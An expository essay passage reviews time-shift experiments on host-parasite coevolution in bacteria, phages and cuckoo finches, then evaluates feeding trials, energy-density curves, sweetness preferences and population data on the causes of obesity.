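In *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, Koskella and Parr (2015) ran a time-shift experiment on wild bacteria. They picked leaves from eight horse chestnut trees in an Oxfordshire park each month from June to September 2011, and froze them. They took 96 bacterial colonies from each tree's September leaves, 768 in all, and tested them against 32 phage samples, one from each tree in each month.

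Of the 768 colonies, 737 grew. The September phage samples infected an average of about 45 of them. The average over all 32 samples was about 16, so the samples from June to August infected an average of only about 6. The September bacteria were therefore much more resistant to phages from earlier months than to phages from September.

But the earlier leaves might have held fewer phages. Koskella and Parr therefore also tested bacteria from July, and the phages from June and July infected them readily. September bacteria were more resistant to the July phages than July bacteria were.

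Contemporary pairs showed none of this. On average, 90% of the bacteria resisted the phages from their own tree in July and 89% did in September, so someone who measured only these pairs would have seen almost no change over the season.

The September bacteria resisted phages from all three earlier months, and resisted phages from other trees about as well as those from their own, which looks like an arms race. Koskella had earlier tested phages from the same trees over the same season and found the opposite pattern, which looks like fluctuating selection. Those phages were most infective to bacteria from the recent past and less so to bacteria from much earlier, and the peak appeared only with bacteria from their own tree.

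Part of the disagreement may come from the difference in generation times. Penczykowski and colleagues give typical generation times of less than an hour for these phages and less than a day for the bacteria, so the same four months can cover many more generations of phages than of bacteria. The bacteria's resistance might also have declined if the researchers had been able to look further back. Koskella and Parr think the difference in generation times cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not account for why the phages adapted to particular trees and the bacteria did not. They suggest that a phage needs a specific adaptation to attach to its host, whereas a bacterium that loses the attachment site becomes resistant to every phage that uses it.

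The more serious problem for the test is that the leaves contained many species. If June's phages specialized in bacteria that had disappeared by September, the September bacteria would resist them without having evolved. Koskella and Parr acknowledge this possibility. Their results fit reciprocal adaptation, but without phage-free trees for comparison, they could not rule out a seasonal turnover of species, which would be closer to environmental shift.

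### Two bacteria inside a worm

A laboratory experiment can exclude turnover of this kind by starting each species from a single clone. Ford, Williams and colleagues (2016) did this in *Co‐evolutionary dynamics between a defensive microbe and a pathogen* with two bacteria that live in the gut of a nematode worm. *Staphylococcus aureus* makes the worm ill. *Enterococcus faecalis* partly protects it by producing chemicals that harm *S. aureus*. It also takes the molecules that *S. aureus* releases to collect iron.

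In each of five populations, Ford and colleagues exposed about 1,000 worms to both bacteria for 24 hours. They then collected bacteria from the guts of ten dead worms and infected the next batch of worms with those bacteria. They did this for ten rounds, taking the worms from the same frozen stock every time so that the worms could not evolve. For comparison, they also passed each bacterial species through worms on its own.

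By round 10, each worm contained more *S. aureus* and less *E. faecalis* than at the start. This apparent advantage for *S. aureus* shrank when the researchers paired one species from round 10 with the other's ancestor. Species that had evolved separately showed no such difference. The success of *S. aureus* therefore depended on the particular opponent it had evolved with, not only on any general improvement at living in worms.

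For the time-shift test, Ford and colleagues paired each species from round 7 with the other species from rounds 4 to 10. *E. faecalis* from round 8 suppressed *S. aureus* better than *E. faecalis* from round 5 did, as expected in an arms race. But *E. faecalis* from round 4 also did significantly better than that from round 5, which would not be expected in an arms race. In the reverse test, *S. aureus* from rounds 4 and 8 likewise outperformed *S. aureus* from round 5. Ford and colleagues conclude that the types common in round 4 had become rare and then returned by round 8.

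The evidence that the two species responded to each other is good, but I think the evidence for a full cycle is weaker. Both tests have a low point at round 5, so anything that weakened the samples frozen in that round could look like a cycle. The genetic data help somewhat, because most mutations that were common in round 5 were rare or gone by round 10, which does not fit an arms race in which each side keeps its old mutations and adds new ones. However, the researchers sequenced only those two rounds, which can show that types were replaced but not that any came back.

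### Forty years of eggs in Zambia

Birds from the 1970s cannot be revived, but their eggs may still be in collections. In *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012) used such a collection to study the cuckoo finch and its main host, the tawny-flanked prinia, a small warbler. Prinia eggs range from white to blue, red and olive green, and each female always lays the same type. Cuckoo finches lay a similar range of eggs but do not seek out matching nests, so they succeed only when their eggs happen to match the host's.

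Spottiswoode and Stevens compared eggs from 2007 to 2009 with eggs that a collector had gathered in the same part of Zambia, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. They could not offer eggs to birds from the earlier decades, so they used resemblance in place of the infection rate. Prinias are more likely to reject an egg that looks different from their own. They measured the light each egg reflected and used a model of bird vision to calculate how different any two eggs would look.

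Cuckoo-finch eggs matched the colours of prinia eggs from their own period better than those from the other period. The eggs of both species also became more varied in colour. This fits fluctuating selection, in which a rare egg colour protects a prinia until that colour becomes common enough for cuckoo finches to match it by chance. As with the bacterial genomes, data from two periods cannot show whether any colour disappeared and returned.

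The old eggs were empty shells and the new ones were mostly full, so the researchers measured 34 eggs before and after emptying them and found no significant difference in colour. Age could be a bigger problem, because if eggs of both species faded in the same way in storage, old parasite eggs would match old host eggs better than new ones, even if neither species had evolved. Dixit, Lund and colleagues used eggs from the same collector in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (2023). They consider serious fading unlikely because the eggs were fairly recent and had been kept in the dark.

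Dixit and colleagues avoided most of this problem by studying the markings on the eggs instead of their background colour. Prinia eggs have more complex markings than cuckoo-finch eggs, and prinias use the difference to spot foreign eggs. Both species should therefore evolve more complex markings, cuckoo finches to match prinia eggs and prinias to keep their own eggs distinguishable. In 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo-finch eggs laid between 1970 and 2020, complexity rose by about 0.5% a year.

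But the mimicry did not improve. A statistical procedure that sorted eggs by complexity alone assigned 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the recent ones to the right species. As with the chestnut leaves, a comparison within each period would have suggested that nothing had changed.

The evidence of change is weaker for the prinias than for the cuckoo finches. The prinias' estimated rise was 0.4 percentage points a year slower, although this difference could be due to chance. Something else might also have changed the eggs of both species. Dixit and colleagues doubt that predators did, because the main ones are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and heat. They also doubt that a warmer climate did, because dark markings absorb heat, so warming should favour simpler eggs.

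### When an exploiter leaves no trace

A time-shift experiment can miss an exploiter. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs*, the bacterium *Ochrobactrum* lived with a phage that infects it. When other bacterial species were present, the researchers found no resistance to the original phage until week six, and then in only about 4% of the bacteria. They ruled out significant reciprocal adaptation, even though the phage was exploiting the bacterium throughout.

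When *Ochrobactrum* and its phage lived without other species, 54% of the bacteria were resistant by week two. Bacteria from every date showed much the same pattern of resistance, resisting the original phage best and later phages less well. The phages had kept adapting after the bacteria's first response, but the bacteria had not made a matching series of responses.

A new exploiter would be just as hard to detect. If a cuckoo arrived on an island last year, its hosts would not have had time to respond, and hosts from before and after its arrival would be equally easy to fool. Population size can also matter. *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution* reports that large populations of a host and a pathogen showed the rise and fall of fluctuating selection in the hosts' fertility, but small populations did not.

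Reciprocal adaptation can also occur without an exploiter, since two competitors can adapt to each other without either one triggering a signal that the other relies on. *Community Complexity Does Not Weaken Pairwise Coevolution in a Soil Bacterial Community* describes time-shift tests on two competing soil bacteria, *Pseudomonas* and *Variovorax*. *Variovorax* that had evolved alongside *Pseudomonas* for six or ten weeks left a smaller share of the original *Pseudomonas* than the original *Variovorax* did.

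## Obesity: what feeding experiments show

Researchers cannot test how people from earlier generations would have responded to modern food, but they can change what living people eat and measure how much of it they choose to eat.

Here the goal is health, and the proxies are signals that people notice while eating, such as sweetness, richness and a full stomach. All three mechanisms could explain why people who follow these signals eat more than they need.

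If the cause is environmental shift, appetite works as it always did but the surroundings have changed. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* notes that in Palaeolithic times energy-dense food was hard to get and supplies were uncertain, which probably favoured a taste for such food and the ability to store fat. Someone with that appetite may gain weight wherever food is plentiful, even if none of it is richer than nuts or honey. If the cause is extreme optimization, the food has changed too, and a person who picks the most appealing option now gets something sweeter or richer than the foods people ate when appetite evolved. If the cause is adversarial exploitation, companies profit when people overeat, so they keep revising their products to sell more.

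If environmental shift explains obesity, people should overeat at ordinary values of a food property. If extreme optimization explains it, their response should keep rising as that property goes beyond its natural range. Exploitation is compatible with both results, as the brood parasites show.

### Four weeks in a hospital ward

The best-known experiment tested *ultra-processed* foods, such as sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, which are made industrially and largely from extracted ingredients and additives. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had ten men and ten women live in a ward at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 28 days. Each person spent two weeks on a diet with 81% of its calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet with none, in random order. The researchers served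 each person about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake was almost the same on both diets.

The researchers had matched the meals for total calories, carbohydrate, fat, sugar, salt, fibre and *energy density* (calories per gram). But the energy densities matched only when drinks were included. The ultra-processed meals were low in fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in drinks, and these heavy, dilute drinks lowered the meals' average energy density. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals contained 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed ones 1.06. Drinks do little to make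 people feel full, so in practice people on the ultra-processed diet were eating food that was nearly twice as energy-dense.

Protein also differed slightly, at 14.0% of the calories in the ultra-processed diet and 15.6% in the other. This may matter because people seem to regulate protein more tightly than other nutrients, an idea known as *protein leverage*. If someone eats until they have had $P$ calories of protein, and protein makes up a fraction $p$ of the food, their total intake is

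$$E = \frac{P}{p}$$

A person who eats 2,500 kcal of the 15.6% diet gets 390 kcal of protein. They would have to eat about 2,790 kcal of the 14.0% diet to get the same amount. The extra 290 kcal is a little over half of the observed difference. Hall and colleagues used a more detailed method and concluded that protein leverage could explain at most about 50% of the difference. They also found it unclear why people would not have picked the dishes with more protein.

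One part of the trial suggests that the effect depends on the menu. Participants spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use, where they ate dishes not served on other days. On those days they ate nearly the same amount on both diets, 2,651 and 2,627 kcal. Confinement may have changed their appetites, or those ultra-processed dishes may have been no easier to overeat than the unprocessed ones.

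The effect might also have been temporary. In *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* (2026), Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed within two more weeks, because intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by 25.5 kcal each day. However, this assumes that intake on the unprocessed diet was constant. It was also falling slightly, by 7.7 kcal each day, and if both trends continued, the gap would take about three weeks to close. The fall on the unprocessed diet may have been due to chance, and a straight line fitted to two weeks of data is a poor basis for predicting the next three. In the second week of each diet, the gap was still 459 kcal a day.

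With only two diets, the trial can't show whether one raised intake or the other lowered it. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, emphasizes the unprocessed diet and how people chose their food while on it. Most blood measurements after the ultra-processed diet were close to their starting values, so that diet may have resembled what the participants normally ate.

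### Later trials of ultra-processed diets

A Japanese trial by Hamano and colleagues found an even larger effect in nine overweight men, who followed each diet for a week. According to *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, the men ate 813.5 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 1.1 kg more. They also got less fibre on that diet (35 g versus 50 g), so the comparison was less well controlled than the NIH one.

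*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of UPDATE, the longest of the trials that supplied all the food. The trial enrolled 55 adults in England who were overweight or obese and got at least half of their calories from ultra-processed food. They ate at home and spent eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one, with a four-week break between. Both diets followed the UK government's guidelines on nutrients, fruit and vegetables. The researchers delivered about 4,000 kcal a day to each participant, far more than most people need, and let them decide how much to eat.

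Participants lost weight on both diets, 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed one and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The difference of 1.01 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 1.87. They reported eating 327 kcal a day less on the minimally processed diet, but the changes in their bodies implied a gap of only about 170 kcal a day.

The weight loss on the ultra-processed diet is the more informative result, because ultra-processed food made up about 91% of participants' calories on that diet, up from about 67% before. The degree of processing therefore cannot by itself determine whether people overeat. The nutritional quality of their food improved, although free food and regular weighing may also have helped them lose weight.

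The comparison between the two diets is weaker. Ten people withdrew during the minimally processed diet and two during the break after it, but none during the ultra-processed diet. The difference in weight loss was also much larger in the first eight weeks, at 1.86 points, than over the whole trial. Dicken and colleagues attribute part of this to people following the diets less closely in the second period. They also acknowledge that the ultra-processed diet was more energy-dense and that participants rated its flavours higher.

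| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Difference in daily intake (ultra-processed minus other) | Change in weight, ultra-processed / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 20 | 2 weeks | +508 kcal | +0.9 kg / −0.9 kg |
| Hamano and colleagues | 9 | 1 week | +813.5 kcal | 1.1 kg more gain on ultra-processed |
| Preston and colleagues | 43 | 3 weeks | No significant difference | No significant change / loss |
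| Dicken and colleagues | 55 | 8 weeks | +327 kcal (self-reported) | −0.9 kg / −1.8 kg |

The third row is a 2025 trial in young men living at home. Rutigliani and colleagues point out that it is odd that the men lost weight on the unprocessed diet without eating less, and that the reported intakes may be wrong. They conclude that the trials do not adequately support a causal link between processed food and obesity. That is a fair objection to treating "ultra-processed" as the cause, but a less persuasive reason to dismiss the large effect in the ward trial, where staff weighed everything people left on their plates. The ward trial's weakness is that its two diets differed in several properties at once.

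### Where people start to eat smaller meals

Energy density is the property for which researchers have the best response curve in people. If someone eats $W$ grams of food with an energy density of $D$, the meal contains

$$C = W \cdot D$$

calories. A person who eats 450 g whatever the food gets 450 kcal at 1 kcal per gram and 900 kcal at 2 kcal per gram. Nutrition researchers call this *passive overconsumption*, because the person takes in more energy without eating more food. To keep calories constant, the person would have to halve the weight of the meal whenever its energy density doubled.

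In *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, Flynn, Hall and colleagues (2022) plotted calories against energy density for 1,519 meals from the 2019 ward trial, leaving out drinks. They adjusted for differences in how much people eat and how much is eaten at each mealtime. Below 1.41 kcal per gram, people ate similar weights of food, and each rise of 1 kcal per gram added 469 kcal to a meal. Above that point, each further rise of 1 kcal per gram went with a drop of 44 kcal, because people reduced the weight of their meals slightly more than was needed to keep calories constant.

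The same analysis of 32,162 meals from a British survey in 2000–2001 found the bend at 1.75 kcal per gram. Meal calories rose by 175 for each extra kcal per gram below that density and fell by 108 above it. The decline became less steep after a second bend at 2.94 kcal per gram.

Flynn and colleagues explain the bend with two signals. Stomach volume limits how much people eat when food is dilute, and the food's calorie content limits it when food is rich. The second signal is partly learned, since people find from experience that a small portion of a rich dish is enough. But some of the decline could come from people deliberately limiting rich food to avoid gaining weight, rather than from appetite.

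The exact position of the bend is uncertain. When the researchers included meals that people had almost finished, they found two bends in the ward data, at 1.08 and 2.89 kcal per gram. When they used the density of the food as served instead of as eaten, the bends were at 1.02 and 1.84.

The curve also gives a rough idea of how much energy density mattered in the ward. Going from the average unprocessed meal, at 1.06 kcal per gram, to the average ultra-processed one, at 1.96, should change the calories in a meal by

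$$469 \times (1.41 - 1.06) - 44 \times (1.96 - 1.41) \approx 140$$

Three such meals a day come to about 420 kcal, most of the 508 kcal difference. The curve comes from the same trial, so this isn't independent evidence, and the denser meals may also have been softer or tastier. But all of the increase comes from the first term. On this estimate, people ate more because the ultra-processed meals were past the curve's bend and the unprocessed ones were below it, and making the food even richer would not have raised their calorie intake further.

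The curve fits environmental shift better than a supernormal stimulus, because both bends are well inside the range of natural foods. Flynn and colleagues give the energy density of cucumber as 0.15 kcal per gram and that of pecan nuts as 7.26. People could overeat at ordinary energy densities if such food was always available. However, whole meals at 2 kcal per gram may have been rare in the past, even if individual foods were much richer.

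People respond differently when they cannot tell that the energy density has changed. Slides published by the National Academies describe a 1998 experiment by Stubbs and colleagues, who secretly varied the energy density of six lean men's food across three 14-day diets. The men ate 2,420 kcal a day at 0.85 kcal per gram, 3,060 at 1.3 and 3,860 at 1.75. They lost 1.2 kg on the first diet, stayed the same weight on the second and gained 0.9 kg on the third.

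If those densities apply to everything they ate, the men ate about 22% less food by weight at the highest density than at the lowest. They would have had to eat about half as much to keep their calories constant. *Impact of physical activity level and dietary fat content on passive overconsumption* likewise found that people ate more calories when researchers raised a meal's fat content and energy density.

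People could recognize the ward meals as ordinary dishes, which may explain why intake stopped rising with those meals but not with the disguised diets. If so, energy density causes the most overeating when the usual cues to it are missing. The overeating would then come from a proxy that failed rather than one that was exaggerated.

### Fat, protein and sugar in mice

Researchers can control an animal's diet for much longer than a person's and test far more combinations. Hu and colleagues (2018) fed mice many diets that varied in fat, protein and sugar, and the mice ate more calories as the share of fat rose. A plausible explanation is that fat tastes good enough to override the signals that normally stop a mouse from eating.

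*Dietary macronutrient content and energy intake in the mouse* reanalyses those data and offers a different explanation. Adding fat to a diet reduces the share of protein and carbohydrate. If mice eat to obtain enough of both, they have to eat more of a fatty diet whether or not they like the taste. This extends the reasoning behind $E = P/p$ to a second nutrient. The mouse would be following ordinary appetites for protein and carbohydrate, and the diet's composition would make it overeat.

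An experiment in *The carbohydrate-insulin model does not explain the impact of varying dietary macronutrients* shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. When the researchers held protein at 10% of calories and raised carbohydrate from 10% to 80%, which necessarily lowered fat from 80% to 10%, mice ate 29.4% fewer calories. The decline could be a response to more carbohydrate, less fat or the food's lower energy density. When the researchers instead fixed fat at 60% and exchanged carbohydrate for protein, intake did not change significantly. This suggests that fat matters more than carbohydrate or protein, and it fits poorly with strong protein leverage.

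Another set of 25 mouse diets had seemed to give a different result. *Cardio-Metabolic Effects of High-Fat Diets and Their Underlying Mechanisms* reports that the mice regulated protein most tightly and carbohydrate less so, while fat had very little effect on how much they ate. According to the reanalysis, the two datasets agree when all the nutrients are considered together. Protein leverage could also be weaker in mice than in some other species, on this account, because the response to carbohydrate partly counteracts it.

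Averages also hide large differences between individuals. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Increased Variation in Body Weight and Food Intake*, linked higher dietary fat to greater variation among mice in both weight and food intake, but found no such link for carbohydrate or protein. Fatty food therefore does not affect every mouse equally, and some mice may account for most of a rise in the average.

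### How sweet is too sweet

People's liking for sweetness varies at least as much. In the usual test, people taste water with different amounts of sugar and rate how much they like each sample. *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes* sorted 146 people by how their ratings changed as the samples got sweeter. Half liked sweetness up to a point and then liked it less, 31.5% liked sweeter samples more throughout, and 18.5% disliked strong sweetness.

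*Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* gives average ratings for 100 people, split into two groups by whether they liked the sweetest sample. Negative ratings mean dislike.

| Sugar (grams per litre, approximate) | 72 "sweet-dislikers" | 28 "sweet-likers" | All 100, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 8.3 | −7.6 | 3.8 |
| 34 | 9.4 | −5.9 | 5.1 |
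| 72 | 15.3 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| 144 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 13.5 |
| 284 | −16.4 | 51.1 | 2.5 |

The groups had to differ at the highest concentration because the researchers defined them that way. But the larger group's liking also peaked at 72 grams per litre, which the definition did not require. The groups did not differ in how sweet they thought the samples were. The weighted average in the last column has a modest peak and describes neither group well.

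Other samples show similar patterns. In *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle*, people in Britain and the United States whose liking peaked and then fell as sugar increased preferred water with about 86 or 171 grams of sugar per litre. Sugar water isn't a normal food, so *Phenol-Rich Food Acceptability* used chocolate pudding, where sweetness also has to offset bitterness. The pudding that most groups of tasters found acceptable had 119 grams of sugar per kilogram. The experiment found no distinct group who disliked sweetness.

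People whose liking peaks and then falls as sweetness increases don't simply want ever sweeter food. The minority whose liking keeps rising are like the cichlids with their shells. This group's liking had not begun to fall at the highest concentration tested, 284 grams per litre, but that is still far less sweet than honey, which is about 80% sugar. None of these tests went beyond the natural range, so they can't show a supernormal response to sweetness.

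They don't rule out exploitation either, because a manufacturer can aim for the peak itself, just as *Vidua* chicks match the mouths of their hosts' young. Liking also differs from intake, since someone can eat a lot of a food they rate as merely pleasant.

### Energy density, palatability and eating speed

The 2019 trial did not support researchers' initial suspicion that people overeat ultra-processed food because it tastes unnaturally good. As *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* points out, participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant. The ratings differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale with a standard error of 3.1, so a true difference of about 11 points is still possible. Participants also gave these ratings after the first bite, and such ratings may not predict when someone stops eating.

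Hall has since run a trial that varies the suspected causes separately. According to his slides, which Food Politics (2024) hosts, each participant ate four diets for a week each. The diets had the same proportions of carbohydrate, fat, protein, fibre, sugar and salt, but differed in energy density and in the share of *hyperpalatable* foods, which are usually defined by particular combinations of fat, sugar, starch and salt. BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists it as completed in August 2025 with 66 participants.

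| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food in meals | Calories from hyperpalatable food in meals | Energy density without drinks (kcal/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |
| Ultra-processed, both high | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |
| Ultra-processed, dense only | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, both low | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |

In an interview with CSPI, an American consumer group, Hall said that people still overate on the diet that was high only in energy density, though perhaps less than on the one that was high in both. He said they did not overeat on the ultra-processed diet that was low in both. This is the strongest evidence so far that energy density matters more than processing, although it comes from an interview rather than full results.

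The trial may understate the role of palatability. The researchers nearly doubled the energy density between the last two diets, but the share of hyperpalatable food rose only from 56% to 74% between the dense diets. Even the minimally processed diet got more than half of its calories from such food. The trial also lacked the fourth combination, a diet high in hyperpalatable food but low in energy density, so nobody can tell from it whether palatability raises intake by itself or only when the food is also dense.

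Eating speed is a further complication. In the 2019 trial, people ate 7.4 grams a minute faster on the ultra-processed diet, possibly because the food was softer. Fast eating may let someone finish a large meal before feeling full. The people who sped up most also tended to increase their calorie intake most, although the correlation was moderate.

In *Texture-based differences in eating rate influence energy intake*, Teo, Lim and colleagues separated the effect of eating speed from that of processing by serving 50 people four lunches, which combined soft or hard textures with minimal or ultra-processing. Texture affected how much people ate. A smaller experiment used the same four combinations for a whole day's food and kept the energy density at 1 kcal per gram. Its 18 participants ate 33% fewer calories when the food was hard, so texture can change intake even when energy density is constant.

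The effect also lasts longer than a day. In 2025, the RESTRUCTURE trial at Wageningen University compared two ultra-processed diets with different textures, each for 14 days. People ate 369 kcal less per day on the diet that took longer to eat, according to EUFIC's *Eating Rate Has Sustained Effects on Energy Intake From Ultra-Processed Diets* (2025). Both diets got about 95% of their calories from ultra-processed food, according to Lasschuijt-Schipper in *the real story about ultra‑processed food*. The diets were therefore almost equally processed, yet intake differed by almost three-quarters as much as in the 2019 trial.

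In the Wageningen thesis *Slowly eating less*, a 20% reduction in eating speed went with roughly an 11% reduction in the amount people ate across 24 ultra-processed breakfasts and lunches.

The evidence is therefore good for energy density and eating speed but weaker for palatability. The effects can't be added together, because dense food that people eat quickly may cause more overeating than either property alone would predict. Soft food and rich food both exist in nature, and neither needs to exceed its natural range to raise intake, but a combination of the two might be outside anything people evolved with. To test for such a supernormal stimulus, researchers would have to vary both properties in steps from ordinary to extreme values, which no trial has yet done.

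### What the origin of a food cannot change

Suppose a bakery's bread has become softer and people now eat more of it. The bakery may have bought a cheaper machine that happens to make soft bread. It may have tried dozens of recipes and dropped the ones that sold badly, without anyone knowing why the soft ones did well. Or its staff may have measured how fast people chew and chosen the texture that made them eat most. A researcher who served this bread in a hospital ward would get the same result in all three cases.

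Random assignment makes the trial convincing, but it also causes this limitation. The researcher decides who eats which food, a hard intervention that overrides whatever normally determines what people eat. Differences in intake must therefore come from the diets. The intervention also removes any evidence about how the food came to have its properties.

Comparing a modern diet with a more traditional one also doesn't help tell the three mechanisms apart. An unprocessed diet removes part of the new environment, any extreme properties of the food and any exploiter's products all at once, so all three mechanisms predict that people will eat less.

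Trials in a ward also leave out many of the ways a company could sell more food. Participants in the 2019 trial did not shop, pay or see advertisements. Outside the ward, price would have favoured the ultra-processed diet, since the ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day cost about $106 a week, compared with $151 for the unprocessed diet. UPDATE came closer to normal conditions by delivering ultra-processed food in its branded packaging, but it did not test the same food without the packaging.

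Feeding trials could help test for exploitation if researchers gave people successive versions of one product and measured whether each made them eat more than the last. But a steady rise in intake would fit blind market selection as well as deliberate design, and it could also be a side effect of cheaper production. To tell these explanations apart, investigators need to know what the manufacturer measured, what it changed, and whether it would have made the same changes if overeating had brought it no profit.

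## Obesity: population comparisons and the conduct of food companies

Feeding trials show which foods people overeat, but not how those foods came to be on sale or how much they contributed to the rise in obesity. Researchers have looked for evidence on both questions by comparing whole populations, tracking animals' weight and studying what food companies did.

### Energy use from hunter-gatherers to rich countries

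One version of the environmental-shift explanation attributes obesity to reduced physical activity rather than a change in food. People in rich countries sit more than their ancestors did, so they may burn fewer calories while still eating as much as an active person needs.

*Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data on 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including hunter-gatherers, herders, farmers and people in industrialized countries. The measurements came from the doubly labelled water method, in which participants drink water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body as water, while the oxygen leaves as both water and carbon dioxide. The difference between the two rates of loss shows how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and so how much energy they use, over one or two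 weeks of normal life.

The researchers then estimated the energy each person spent on physical activity:

$$\text{activity} = 0.9 \times \text{total} - \text{basal}$$

Basal expenditure is the energy the body uses at rest. The factor of 0.9 accounts for the tenth of daily energy used in digestion. Someone who uses 2,500 kcal a day, 1,500 of it basal, uses 750 on activity.

People in richer countries used more energy in total because they had larger bodies. After adjustment for body size, total expenditure fell by about 6% from the least to the most developed populations. Basal expenditure fell by about 11%, while activity expenditure did not change significantly. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, had about the same size-adjusted total as the American and Norwegian groups.

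This is surprising because people in subsistence communities get 5 to 10 times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrialized countries, according to Lea and colleagues. A common explanation is that active bodies save energy elsewhere. The figures for activity are less certain than those for total expenditure, because only 1,300 people in the sample had their basal expenditure measured. For populations with no such measurements, including the Hadza, the researchers estimated it from body size.

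Differences in total energy expenditure explained little of the difference in body fat. Among men, a difference in size-adjusted expenditure equal to the largest gap between economic groups was associated with a difference of about one percentage point in body fat. Men in the most developed group had 12.5 points more body fat than the hunter-gatherers. McGrosky and colleagues conclude that reduced expenditure accounts for at most about a tenth of the increase in body fat, and that eating more has been roughly ten times as important.

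The first conclusion is stronger than the second. The researchers inferred food intake from expenditure, reasoning that people whose weight is stable must take in as much energy as they use. But heavier people need more energy, so heavier populations would have a higher intake whatever first made them heavy. The other nine-tenths is what expenditure did not explain. McGrosky and colleagues acknowledge that it could include the effects of better absorption of processed food and of pollutants that promote fat storage. Physical activity might also help regulate hunger, in which case inactivity could cause weight gain without much reducing the calories a person burns.

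Comparisons over time also count against the idea that people gained weight because they burned less energy. *Doubly labelled water assessment of energy expenditure* notes that the energy people used for activity did not decline while obesity rose.

McGrosky and colleagues also had data on diet for 25 of the populations. Populations that got more of their calories from ultra-processed food had more body fat, even after adjustment for age, sex, energy expenditure and economic development. Meat consumption showed no such association. These correlations come from a single point in time, and countries that eat more processed food differ from others in many other ways.

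### People who leave a traditional way of life

Comparing people of the same ancestry removes some of those differences. Lea and colleagues describe research among the Turkana of Kenya, the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Orang Asli of Malaysia, where some people still herd, farm or forage while others have moved into towns or a cash economy. They say that studies within such groups have found that industrialization affects health, which strengthens the evidence from comparisons between groups.

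The Turkana are traditionally nomadic herders. In 2020, Amanda Lea and other members of the Turkana project reported that those living in cities had worse cardiovascular and metabolic health than those still herding, partly because they ate more refined carbohydrates. People born in cities had worse health as adults, whatever their current way of life. People who move to cities may differ from those who stay, for example in wealth or earlier health. Following the same people before and after they moved would remove that problem.

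Obesity clearly meets the first of the three criteria for an evolutionary mismatch, since body fat is higher in industrialized populations. It partly meets the second, which requires a specific environmental difference. Energy expenditure is a poor candidate, and diet is a better one because the feeding trials support it. But "diet" covers many differences, and the population data don't isolate any of them. The third criterion requires a biological mechanism. The trials suggest that people eat soft, energy-dense food faster than their bodies register it, but the genetic evidence remains limited.

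These criteria don't test for an exploiter. A herder who moves to a city encounters plentiful food, richer food and food companies' products all at once.

Some animals provide a cleaner case of environmental shift because nobody profits when they overeat. *How Much Should We Weigh for a Long and Healthy Life Span* cites a study of baboons in which those with abundant, easily reached food averaged 23.2% body fat, compared with 1.9% for those feeding in the wild. In *Large Lemurs*, Mellor, Cuthill and colleagues (2020) compared 13 lemur species in captivity and found that adaptation to unpredictable conditions might explain why some gain so much weight. These cases suggest that a change in food supply alone can cause severe obesity, although the baboons' food may have been richer as well as easier to get.

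### Are animals near people getting fatter?

Food companies may not fully explain human weight gain if animals, which are not their customers, have gained weight too. In *Canaries in the coal mine*, Klimentidis, Beasley and colleagues (2010) examined the weights of more than 20,000 animals of eight species, including laboratory monkeys and rodents, pet dogs and cats, and feral rats. They divided 12 populations by sex, and average weight had risen in all 24 resulting groups.

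*Canaries in the coal mine* gives the probability of all 24 trends going the same way by chance as $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. If each group were equally likely to gain or lose weight, this would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

where the factor of 2 allows for all the groups rising or all falling. However, the calculation treats the groups as independent. Males and females from the same colony eat the same food in the same rooms, so if one sex gains weight, the other probably will too. With only 12 independent trends, the probability rises to about 1 in 2,000. That would still be unlikely to happen by chance, but it is some 4,000 times more likely than the published figure.

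The trends in individual groups were also less convincing than the combined result. Katsnelson's *Lab Animals and Pets Face Obesity Epidemic* reports that fewer than half of the groups showed a statistically significant rise when analysed separately. The researchers also counted obese animals, defined as those heavier than 85% of the earliest animals in their group. Live Science's *Obesity On the Rise in Animals* reports that obesity rose by this measure in 23 of the 24 groups.

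The animals' diets affect what we can infer about human obesity from their weight trends. Feral rats in Baltimore became more than 40% heavier, but they scavenge human refuse, which has probably become richer. If companies design food that people overeat, rats may overeat the leftovers, even though nobody was trying to fatten them. Pets eat food that companies sell to their owners, and often table scraps. The laboratory animals are therefore the most informative. Control mice from the US National Toxicology Program, for example, became 10% to 12% heavier per decade between 1982 and 2003.

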